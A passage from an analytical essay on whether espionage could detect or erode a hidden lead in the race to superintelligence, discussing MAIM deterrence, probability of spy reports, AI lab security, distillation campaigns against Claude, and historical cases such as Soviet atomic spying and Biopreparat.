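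A second report that only repeats the first leaves the chance at 24%. This happens easily when two sources have heard the same gossip. In December 2026, a service with people at several AI companies could have received several reports that Anthropic had broken a major cipher, all based on the same false rumour. Analysts who counted the reports as independent would have become more confident with each one.

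The result also depends heavily on what the government believed beforehand. The table uses the same sources but varies the starting point.

| Independent reports | Starting belief of 1% | Starting belief of 5% | Starting belief of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 24% | 60% |
| Two | 27% | 65% | 90% |
| Three | 69% | 92% | 98% |

Delaney suspects that many influential people in China doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence. A government with that doubt belongs in the 1% column, and would need three independent reports to reach the level of belief that a more worried government reached after one or two.

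Fabrication has a similar effect. If AI-assisted liars pushed the rate of false reports from 10% to 30%, one report would raise the estimated chance of a lead from 5% to less than 10%, and two would raise it to only about 17%. Silence would not be very reassuring either, since with the original figures, a source who reported nothing would lower the estimate from 5% to a little over 2%.

Real leaders don't update their beliefs this neatly. Rehman recounts for the Modern War Institute that after the Soviet atomic test in 1949, some senior American officials "did not believe, or did not want to believe", that their country had lost its monopoly, and needed further intelligence to persuade them. They were resisting physical evidence of a weapon their own country had already built. A report about AI would probably rest on someone's word or some copied files, and would concern a capability nobody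 had seen before.

### Missed leads and false alarms

In the 1,000 cases above, a government relying on the single source would miss 20 real leads and raise 95 false alarms. If it demanded stronger evidence, it would raise fewer false alarms but miss more leads.

Arnold fears that if the United States missed a Chinese lead, China could reach superintelligence first and quickly become an unmatched power. But James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that advanced AI won't give any state a reliable way to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons or to block all of them in flight, so even a state with a huge lead couldn't safely invade another nuclear power. If Fearon is right, a country that missed a rival's lead could lose much of its wealth and influence but would probably survive.

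A false alarm could lead a government to sabotage a harmless project, and the victim might retaliate. By the usual rule of minimising expected harm, a government that considered a missed lead nine times as bad as a false alarm should act once it thought the chance of a lead was above 10%. In the example, a single report raises the chance to 24%, so the government would act, even though about three in four such reports are wrong. The more a state fears superintelligence in a rival's hands, the weaker the evidence it will act on, which is why the RAND critics worry about a hair trigger.

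Arnold describes a spiral in which each government expects to be attacked as soon as its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, and so decides to attack first. This can happen even if neither side has a lead. In the same collection, Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish between wars to secure AI's advantages and wars to deny them to a rival. A false alarm could prompt the second kind even if nobody had an advantage.

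Leaders might also believe a report but do too little because they find every available response too extreme. Wildeford and Delaney point out that most people see training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as unthinkable. A response might also fail. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. In the war games Abecassis had seen, covert sabotage slowed both countries' projects but stopped neither.

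### The reply that any race has this problem

Hendrycks and Khoja answered Arnold and the RAND critics in September 2025. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but argue that these dangers come with any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They say MAIM would at least give states ways to warn each other and to start with small attacks instead of large ones.

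This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that spies could detect a hidden lead, and it concedes much of what the sceptics say about the difficulty. MAIM also makes accurate intelligence more important. In an ordinary race, a false report might lead a government to spend too much on its own AI projects, but under MAIM the government has threatened to attack based on such reports. Hendrycks and Khoja would say that it might attack even without MAIM. That is possible, but a declared threat makes it harder for leaders to wait for better evidence.

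Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, but no rival seems willing to test the threat. This partly answers the objection that AI has no clear line to cross. But a covert AI lead gives no signal as obvious as a nationwide power outage.

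*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but would need a believable threat to get the inspections. The state might have to threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI instead, which Abecassis considers unprecedented and close to blackmail. The objection is strongest when a state knows almost nothing about a rival's AI work, since one with a few good sources might know enough to press for its first inspections.

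Mazarr would replace the threat of attack with a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would still spy to learn as much as it could about AI work in China and elsewhere. A false alarm would then be less likely to start a war, if both governments kept their promises when they were frightened.

The most useful part of Hendrycks and Khoja's reply may be the idea of starting with small steps. A government that put the chance of a lead at 24% could ask questions, issue a warning or look for a second source, and wait until it was surer before doing anything more serious. That would make false alarms less dangerous, but it would not help a government that had missed the lead, which would have no reason to take even the first step.

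## The case that spying matters mainly because it closes the lead

People who argue over whether spies would find a hidden lead assume that the lead would still exist when the spies looked. Some people doubt that it would, because if many foreign spies were stealing a laboratory's work, the laboratory might never get far enough ahead to have much to hide.

### A lead that leaks as it grows

Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in June 2024 in Situational Awareness, which predicted that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs behind human-level AI to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026. Chinese companies are still some months behind, and no public evidence shows that spies delivered the breakthroughs, although a successful theft might leave none.

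Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, went further. The two brothers work at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including laboratory researchers and former state hackers, and concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. "Until we've secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose," they wrote. They added that US agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, which is one reason China might know more than Washington about OpenAI's latest work, as The Cipher Brief feared.

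Their interviewees thought it quite possible that China would watch an American laboratory approach superintelligence, steal what it needed to reproduce the work, and then quietly sabotage the laboratory. Chinese companies would then use the stolen technology to build superintelligence themselves. In this account, China detects the American lead but uses that knowledge to take the lead.

Much of the evidence comes from unnamed sources. Insiders told Harris and Harris that states were regularly stealing model weights, and one described a running joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". The joke is evidence that staff suspected theft, but it doesn't establish what, if anything, spies had taken.

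Even if a rival's spies penetrated a laboratory completely, the laboratory would keep some lead, because copying takes time. In the earlier example, a laboratory makes four years of efficiency gains in one. If a rival copied each new method three months after its invention, the laboratory would stay about 3.2 times as efficient as the rival (100^¼) and would never get thirtyfold ahead. With a one-month delay it would be about 1.5 times as efficient, and with a six-month delay, ten times. At the ordinary pace of progress, a three-month delay would make it only about 33% more efficient. A rival that nearly kept up through theft in normal times could therefore still fall well behind during an intelligence explosion, and its spies would then have a lead to report.

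### Why they want much stronger security

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead gives a country time to be careful. A country one or two years ahead could stop for six months to make sure its AI was safe, whereas one a month or two ahead could not. Situational Awareness also warns that weak security would let in Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China, and that a terrorist group could remove the safeguards from a stolen model.

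Competition makes each company reluctant to slow down for security, but Aschenbrenner argues that the country would be better off doing research at 90% of full speed if that kept the results from being stolen immediately. A security expert told him that even after a private crash programme to improve security, China could probably steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority. Getting the risk of theft below 10% would take something close to a government project.

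In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) stressed that secure data centres and trustworthy supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months. The article, published on the national security site War on the Rocks, responded to Dario Amodei's proposal that laboratories be required to publish their safety tests and plans. Arnold, who has written at length on the harms of government secrecy, favours disclosure but points out that it does not prevent theft.

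Arnold proposes rules that get stricter as models become more dangerous. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Developers of riskier models would have to test them and keep their weights and new algorithms secret. The most dangerous would need government-audited data centres, staff with security clearances and a classification system that treated the models as state secrets. But Arnold relies heavily on the Gladstone report to describe the state of the laboratories, so the essay adds little independent evidence that spies are inside them.

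### How fast each kind of secret closes the gap

A thief who has the computers to run stolen *model weights* can use them immediately, saving months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training cost. Toner (2026), who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, estimated in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the weights of a leading model fill several terabytes. That size makes them hard but not impossible to copy out.

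Computing power limits what a country can do with what it steals. An article in Just Security, a US law and policy journal, cites a Federal Reserve estimate from October 2025 that the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%. If both countries ran the same automated researcher on all their chips, the United States would have more than five times as many copies. Delaney gives this gap as a reason China might fail to keep up even with identical models. Aschenbrenner expected that China could build data centres faster than the United States, in which case the gap would not protect the American lead for long.

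A stolen *method* takes longer to become useful than a stolen model, because the thief has to build it into its own software and train a model with it. It then improves every model the thief trains, whereas a stolen model soon goes out of date. Some of a laboratory's advantage may also lie in its researchers' sense of which experiments are worth trying, which a spy would struggle to copy because it is not easily written down.

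Knowing that something *works* mainly redirects effort. Situational Awareness describes how Enrico Fermi's measurements in 1940 suggested that graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor, and how he reluctantly agreed not to publish them. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly, and the German project chose heavy water instead. A spy who reported only that graphite worked would not have given the Germans a reactor design, but might have made them check Bothe's result.

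### Distillation

A company can also copy some of a rival's capability without breaking in. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models, as Google does to make its small, cheap Gemini Flash models. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model in violation of its terms.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese laboratory that wants Claude's answers has to go through resellers, who spread its requests over thousands of accounts. The laboratory sends huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at one skill, such as writing software, and trains its own model on the best answers. It can also have Claude grade its model's work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning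 behind a finished answer.

In that February announcement, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The same month OpenAI wrote to a House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, partly "through new, obfuscated methods", according to Defense One (2026).

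The White House joined the accusers on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models (quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*). The memo did not name any companies, and it does not seem to have deterred many. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba's AI laboratory of using almost 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June.

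China rejected the charges. A foreign ministry spokesperson called them groundless and a smear on the achievements of China's AI industry (O'Brien's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026)). In September the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, said that American firms had distilled Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). The ministry is right that the technique is common, but its statement, as Xinhua reports it, does not address the fraudulent accounts.

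Distillation happens, but how much it has helped China is much less certain. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies infer this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, and some of their dates conflict with the models' release dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but both came out later that year.

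In April, Toner thought it unlikely that distillation was even the main reason Chinese companies kept up. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supports sanctions against the companies but concedes that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one of them. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* sees a sign of distillation in the steady gap of a few months between the best American and Chinese models, which it interprets as the time needed to distil a new model and release a copy. But a steady gap could also come from reading American papers, hiring experienced researchers and working hard.

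The campaigns are evidence against the most extreme claims of Chinese penetration. *Situational Awareness* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's assumption that China was downloading American laboratories' research and code every night. But a company that already had Claude's weights could query its own copy as often as it liked, and would not need thousands of false accounts and millions of exchanges that Anthropic might notice. Chinese intelligence could have stolen weights and kept them from Chinese companies, but then the theft would have done little to close the commercial gap.

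Distillation works only on models that outsiders can query. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which it could not have done before the release. Distillation therefore helps rivals catch up with released models but reveals little about how far ahead the unreleased ones are. It could even mislead a government whose companies match the best public American models into thinking they have caught up. It also gives American laboratories another reason to keep their best models private.

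Anthropic, the target of MiniMax's spying, noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and so learned what a Chinese competitor was working on.

### Security that also blinds the rival

Better security would keep out spies who only want to monitor progress as well as those who want to steal. This is awkward for supporters of MAIM, which works only if each side can see what the other is doing.

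Delaney concludes that those who prefer MAIM to an American race to superintelligence should not aim for security level 5, the top of RAND's scale. With weaker security, rivals could see more and their cyberattacks would work better, so they would have less need for missiles. This advice depends on that preference, and Delaney tells those who prefer racing to harden the data centres instead.

Theft itself might also keep the peace. Delaney notes that if China could still steal weights well into an intelligence explosion, the United States might never gain a large lead, and China would have no reason to attack. The drawback is that China would also obtain each American advance.

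Arnold's call for military-grade security came out on 6 August 2025. Eight days later, in AI Frontiers, Arnold warned that rivals who could not observe each other might attack by mistake, but also that there was "a fine line" between spying to monitor a rival and stealing its secrets to overtake it. A laboratory that finds an intruder in its network can rarely tell which the intruder is doing. The intruder's own government may not have decided, because an intelligence service that broke in to read schedules will probably not ignore the model weights if it finds them.

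Those who want lockdown reply that nobody can leave a weakness open for observers alone. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* summarises Gladstone's warning that today's best data centres are exposed both to theft and to cheap attacks that could disable them for months. Arnold cites attacks costing less than $20,000, which a criminal gang could afford to carry out.

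Delaney's advice is less reckless than it sounds in this reply. A laboratory at level 4 should still withstand criminals, terrorists and even the routine operations of the strongest states. The remaining risk comes from a few governments making an exceptional effort, and those are the governments that MAIM needs to keep informed. They are also the ones with enough chips to make good use of a stolen model, so their thefts matter most, and stopping at level 4 would do least to prevent them.

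### Spies in a model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of a race to advanced AI that helps show how a shrinking lead could be dangerous. Each project chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Caution slows a project down, so the model subtracts the safety level from the project's capability, and the project with the higher result wins. A project gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if its rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a project doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

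Suppose two projects both know that one is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − *d* to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower will therefore hold back as long as *s* is no higher than *d*/*e*, so the leader can't choose a higher safety level without being overtaken.

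With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. If spies halve the lead, the chance rises to 75%. If the leader then discovers the theft and enmity on both sides rises to 1, the chance reaches 80%. These numbers are invented, but the model implies that spying makes disaster more likely both by narrowing the lead and by increasing enmity.

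In this model, knowing how the projects compare can also be dangerous, because a leader that knows its lead is narrow may cut corners. This conflicts with the hope that visibility would calm a race. In a later model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, however, a close race is in some conditions safer than a very uneven one. A project that is far behind a hated rival may see recklessness as its only chance, and stolen secrets could give it a better chance.

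There are good reasons to doubt how much we can learn about spying from such models. A leader can use its lead to be careful only if it knows it has one. If both sides kept perfect secrets, a cautious government would have to assume its rival was level with it, and would spend no more on safety than in a close race. One answer is that methods can stay secret while everyone knows roughly how capable each project is, but then somebody has to make the projects disclose their capabilities honestly.

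The models also leave out most of what a frightened government might do, such as imposing sanctions or starting a war, and one missing option could reverse the result. Espionage also doesn't always increase hostility. Governments assume that others spy on them and often react mildly when they catch someone, though they take it more seriously when they find an unsuspected spy in a very sensitive job.

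Locking everything down to keep spies out also has drawbacks. Secrecy could stop a warning about a dangerous system from reaching other laboratories. Strict vetting could turn away talented people, who might then go to a less careful competitor. Secrecy rules also tend to spread and outlast the reasons for them.

### Seeing without stealing

The trade-off between security and visibility would be much less severe if a rival could learn how capable a project was without also learning how to build its models. Toner's testimony suggests that these two kinds of information can mostly be kept apart. Toner wants laboratories to disclose the results of their capability tests, the goals they train models to pursue, their reasons for thinking their precautions are good enough, and how much of their own research AI now does. None of this would tell a competitor how to build the model, and architectures,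 training recipes and datasets would stay secret.

Toner, writing for American readers, suggests disclosing different facts to different audiences. The public could see some of them, the government could receive whatever bears on national security, and independent auditors could check the most sensitive material inside the company's offices. Figures on automated research would be especially useful here, because Toner wants them disclosed so that an intelligence explosion could not happen in secret. Disclosure would also add less risk than it seems to, since spies may already be able to reach the information on company computers.

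Extending this to a rival state is harder. The rival would still learn from test results what was possible, and so where to direct its own research. A laboratory could also submit its second-best model for inspection and hide its best. To rule that out, inspectors would need to know how the laboratory was using all its chips, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give the other's inspectors that much access soon. Delaney recommends research on verification whichever outcome one prefers, because it would at least give governments the option of an enforceable agreement.

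In the meantime, security need not be equally tight everywhere. The RAND levels cover only model weights, so a laboratory could protect its weights at level 5 and still let its government tell a rival when the next large training run would finish and how the last model had done on agreed tests. The rival would have no reason to trust these statements, but its spies could concentrate on finding any model that had not been disclosed, which might require only one well-placed source and no stolen files.

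## What spies found out about earlier secret programmes

A single well-placed source has sometimes exposed an entire secret programme. In other cases, governments had good sources but took years to act on their reports. For a few programmes from the 1940s to the 1980s, historians can now compare what spies reported with what the programmes were doing, because archives have opened and former intelligence officers have talked.

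### Soviet spies and the atomic bomb

The best-documented case is the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme in which the United States built the first atomic bombs with British and Canadian help. Soviet spies knew of the work almost from the start. In July 1941 a British committee known as MAUD concluded that a bomb would need about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium and take two to three years to build. David Holloway, a Stanford historian of the Soviet bomb, says in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that the report reached Moscow in October 1941, the same month President Roosevelt heard its findings. The source was John Cairncross, a British civil servant and secret communist. The historian John Earl Haynes told the Nuclear Museum that Cairncross was then secretary to Lord Hankey, who chaired the committee supervising the British atomic work.

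Soviet leaders did nothing with the report because the German army was advancing on Moscow and the weapon was three years away. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, also distrusted the material from Cairncross and four other British spies because it seemed too good. According to Cook's *Radioactive Leak*, Beria thought the atomic reports were probably a ploy to make the Soviet Union waste money on a dead end.

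Other evidence arrived in 1942. The physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics, concluded that there must be a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April, as The New York Review of Books recounts. Stalin also received information about German work on a bomb, and in September he ordered a study of whether a bomb was possible. That autumn, after about a year, the MAUD report finally reached someone who could judge it: Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who came to lead the Soviet project. He understood it immediately. He wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought, and that very good physicists had clearly written the report.

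The most important later source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team. According to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, Fuchs was one of three Britons with complete access to research in New York on separating uranium, and worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from August 1944 to June 1946. The Americans had accepted Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy and made no enquiries of their own. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, sent secrets before Fuchs did, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. Both men were communists who had volunteered to spy. Fewer than one in a thousand Manhattan Project employees spied for the Soviet Union, but together they delivered about 10,000 pages of technical material.

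Soviet leaders still gave their own project little support. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) reproduces a letter that Kurchatov sent to Beria in September 1944. He had just studied 3,000 pages of new intelligence, which described a concentration of scientific and engineering resources "unprecedented in the history of world science". He wrote that the Soviet effort remained "completely unsatisfactory". His laboratory had about 100 people that year, including support staff. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria asked for another 400.

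Historians disagree about how far disbelief caused the delay. Kovalchuk and colleagues, of the Kurchatov Institute, write that Beria treated the intelligence "with the utmost care". Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about Holloway's book, quotes a KGB officer who recalled that Beria suspected disinformation from the beginning. Both accounts could be true, since someone who feared a trick might study the reports carefully and still withhold funding. The war would have limited spending in any case.

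Shortly before the first American test, Soviet agents reported that it would take place on 10 July 1945, use plutonium and have the force of about 5,000 tons of TNT. The test came six days later and was at least four times as powerful. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Fuchs also reported that the United States planned to use the bomb against Japan, but Holloway said in 2018 that he had seen no document showing that Soviet leaders knew this. He believes the bombing of Hiroshima shocked Stalin. Two weeks after the bombing, Stalin made building a Soviet bomb the state's highest priority, and by 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people.

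Spies did better at measuring the American lead after the war. The United States had only nine bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947, and Carnegie Quarterly says that, thanks to Fuchs, Soviet leaders knew these were too few to seriously threaten their country. Stalin took a hard line over Berlin and Eastern Europe, and accurate intelligence about the American lead may have made him bolder.

Soviet leaders were slow to act on the hydrogen bomb too. Fuchs passed on an American design concept in 1948, and Soviet physicists recommended developing a weapon in the summer of 1949. Beria, preoccupied with the first atomic test, did nothing until President Truman announced in early 1950 that the United States would build a hydrogen bomb. Stalin signed the orders within weeks. By the time the Americans tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, Fuchs was in prison. Soviet officials weren't sure what kind of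 device it was and didn't know how powerful the explosion had been.

### How much time the theft saved

The first Soviet bomb used the American plutonium design. Two spies had supplied that design separately, which helped convince Soviet scientists that it was genuine. Kurchatov couldn't tell most colleagues where the information came from, so he presented it as suggestions for research. His physicists were using stolen information while Beria still doubted it. This supports the view that spying matters mainly because it erodes a lead, since theft can start to close the lead before the thief's government fully accepts that it exists.

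Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project range widely. Kovalchuk and colleagues put it at about a year, though their institute is named after Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, and has some reason to favour a low figure. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified American records, puts it at a year or two, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy at 18 months or more. Carnegie Quarterly reports that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which implies a saving of roughly two to three years. The historian Michael Gordin questions whether the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously, but he agrees that the data greatly reduced their uncertainty. All these estimates are judgements about what would have happened without the spying.

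The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted 49 months. If spying saved the Soviet Union one year, it shortened the monopoly by about a fifth, and if three years, by about two-fifths. The United States still had a four-year lead over a rival that had copied its design.

A shortage of uranium limited what the Soviet Union could do with the stolen design, much as a shortage of chips would limit what a thief could do with a stolen AI model. In August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get enough uranium for its project. That year the physicist Yulii Khariton and a colleague had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov thought had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. By the lowest published estimate of how much espionage helped, this one find helped about as much as all the spying.

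### Bletchley Park and its two audiences

At Bletchley Park, British codebreakers read messages that German forces had enciphered with Enigma and other machines. Thousands of people worked to maintain this covert lead over Germany. One of them, Cairncross, was a translator in a section called Hut 3 (the Nuclear Museum's biography) and gave the Soviet Union copies of the deciphered messages.

Some of those messages came from Tunny, a more sophisticated machine that senior German commanders used. According to a history note from the US Department of Defense (2015), Cairncross's information most likely enabled the Soviets to prepare for the German offensive at Kursk in July 1943. Spartacus Educational's *John Cairncross* quotes a claim that decrypts of German air force messages also helped Soviet pilots destroy more than 500 aircraft at their airfields. Wartime counts of destroyed aircraft were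 often too high, so the figure may be exaggerated. The KGB's archives record 5,832 documents from Cairncross between 1941 and 1945.

Soviet intelligence distrusted most of this material until 1943. Military messages may have been easier to learn to trust than atomic secrets, because a report that a German division was moving could be checked against events within days, while a report about an atomic bomb could not.

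Soviet intelligence learned of Britain's codebreaking lead through Cairncross and benefited from it without having to break the ciphers itself. This did little to reduce Britain's advantage over Germany, because the Soviet Union was fighting the same enemy. If a German spy had delivered the same documents, Germany could have changed its ciphers and eliminated much of Britain's lead.

Germany never confirmed that the British were reading Enigma. Its naval commanders became suspicious several times when they lost submarines, but their experts concluded that the cipher was sound and looked for other explanations, such as radar or treachery. Even so, in February 1942 the Atlantic submarines switched to an Enigma machine with a fourth rotor as a precaution, which shut the British out for about ten months.

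The British worked hard to protect the secret. Before attacking a convoy they had found through decrypts, they might send an aircraft over it so that the crews would think it had spotted them. British counterintelligence also controlled almost all of Germany's agents in Britain and used them to send false reports. Sympathy mattered too, because communism attracted some educated Britons in the 1930s and the Soviet Union became an ally in 1941, whereas hardly anyone at Bletchley Park wanted Hitler to win. Soviet spies, but not German ones, also penetrated the Manhattan Project.

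### Fear of a German bomb

The Allies had good reason to fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in late 1938, and the German army began a uranium programme the next year. By the summer of 1940, according to Kovalchuk and colleagues, Germany controlled Czech uranium mines, more than 1,000 tons of Belgian uranium concentrate and a Norwegian heavy-water plant. An analyst who judged the programme by its scientists and raw materials would have thought it formidable.

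But the German programme began to stall in 1942, and by 1943 it was effectively no longer competing to build a bomb. Holloway cites an estimate that only about 1,000 people worked on it in all. When Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 how much money a bomb would need, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided the physicists weren't serious.

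The Allies confirmed by late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but only by sending a mission to look. The mission, called Alsos, was made up of scientists and soldiers who followed the invading armies and captured German physicists, laboratories and papers. A review in War on the Rocks describes the mission's constant difficulty in collecting information aggressively without revealing how far the American project had got. Asking a foreign physicist detailed questions about plutonium, for example, reveals an interest in it.

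This was a false alarm, and such alarms are hard for a watching government to rule out. A spy can show that a project exists with one document, but an intelligence service can't show that there is no serious project without knowing about every place where one could be. The fear helped persuade the Allies to build their own bomb.

German scientists did not realise that the Americans were ahead. Heisenberg and several colleagues were prisoners at Farm Hall, a bugged English country house, when the BBC's six o'clock news reported the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Heisenberg was sceptical and suggested that some amateur had fooled the Americans. By the nine o'clock news the physicists had accepted that it was an atomic bomb.

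### The first Soviet test

The United States then misjudged the Soviet programme. In October 1946 American intelligence expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that the forecast became more precise but less accurate as analysts worked on it. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its bomb five days later. Burr found that they gave the mid-1953 date again on 20 September, three days before Truman announced the test.

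Aircraft filters revealed the explosion, but a human source had given an important clue more than two years earlier. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a plant near Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had started making very pure calcium and sending it to the Soviet Union. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, about 70 to 120 times the rate of the entire United States, which made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and the analysts knew of no other reason to make so much of it.

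The evidence kept improving. An officer's account that the CIA later declassified describes a search for engineers who had fled Bitterfeld or would sell information about it. In mid-1947 a source supplied shipping papers for three railway wagons bound for a Soviet uranium plant, and wartime aerial photographs supported the production figures. Analysts calculated from the amount of calcium that the Soviet Union could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

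They then dismissed this figure because it required more uranium ore than they thought the country had. Their estimate of the ore came from pre-war geological surveys, and they didn't know that the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals. Steury suggests that analysts trained as scientists may have trusted the survey data more than a spy's reports. The source had good access, the reports arrived promptly and analysts saw their connection to the bomb, but they still relied on a proxy they could measure.

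Overwork and weak counterintelligence also contributed. The CIA office responsible wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was specifically about the Soviet atomic programme. A country that doesn't know what its rivals have stolen will tend to overestimate its own lead, and the office's analysts believed that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project. The CIA still held this view in July 1950, months after a British court had convicted Fuchs.

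A spy inside the Soviet project could have misled the Americans in the opposite direction. Kurchatov originally planned to have the first bombs ready in 1947, but had to postpone repeatedly. A spy who copied the original schedule would have sent Washington a genuine document with a date two years too early.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for longer. The Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons, took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union had signed it but secretly expanded its programme, largely through Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the wider programme.

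Western governments had grounds to suspect that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk after spores escaped from a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. A factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons, so satellite photographs couldn't show which kind a factory was.

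The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a visit to Paris. He described a large network of institutes and its work on diseases such as plague. British and American leaders confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with the evidence in 1990, and their inspectors visited several sites in January 1991. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, confirmed Pasechnik's account and added to it.

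Britain and the United States used Pasechnik's information almost entirely to detect the Soviet biological weapons programme. They did not use it to copy the Soviet weapons because they had renounced their own. This is the clearest historical example of a government learning about a rival's secret capability without catching up, but neither China nor the United States has renounced advanced AI.

### How long it took leaders to act

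In the cases below, the delay runs from the first good evidence to the point at which leaders gave the matter priority.

| Secret | Watching state | First good evidence | Leaders gave it priority | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British and American atomic bomb | Soviet Union | October 1941 | August 1945 | Nearly 4 years |
| American hydrogen bomb | Soviet Union | 1948 | February 1950 | About 2 years |
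| Soviet uranium production | United States | January 1947 | September 1949 | More than 2½ years |
| Biopreparat | Britain and United States | October 1989 | 1990 | Less than a year |

Getting a source was often easier than getting leaders to act. In the first three cases, public events (the bombing of Hiroshima, Truman's announcement and the Soviet test) did more than the spies' reports to make leaders act. The start dates are partly a matter of judgement, and leaders sometimes took smaller steps earlier, as Stalin did in 1942. Even so, a government that needed two years to act on good evidence would be far too slow if a rival's AI could pull ahead in months.

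Pasechnik had several advantages over a source who passes documents in secret. As a director he understood the programme, and British officials could question him in person for as long as they needed. They also already suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty, so they were readier to believe him. A senior AI researcher who defected might persuade a government just as quickly, provided it already took the possibility of a hidden lead seriously.

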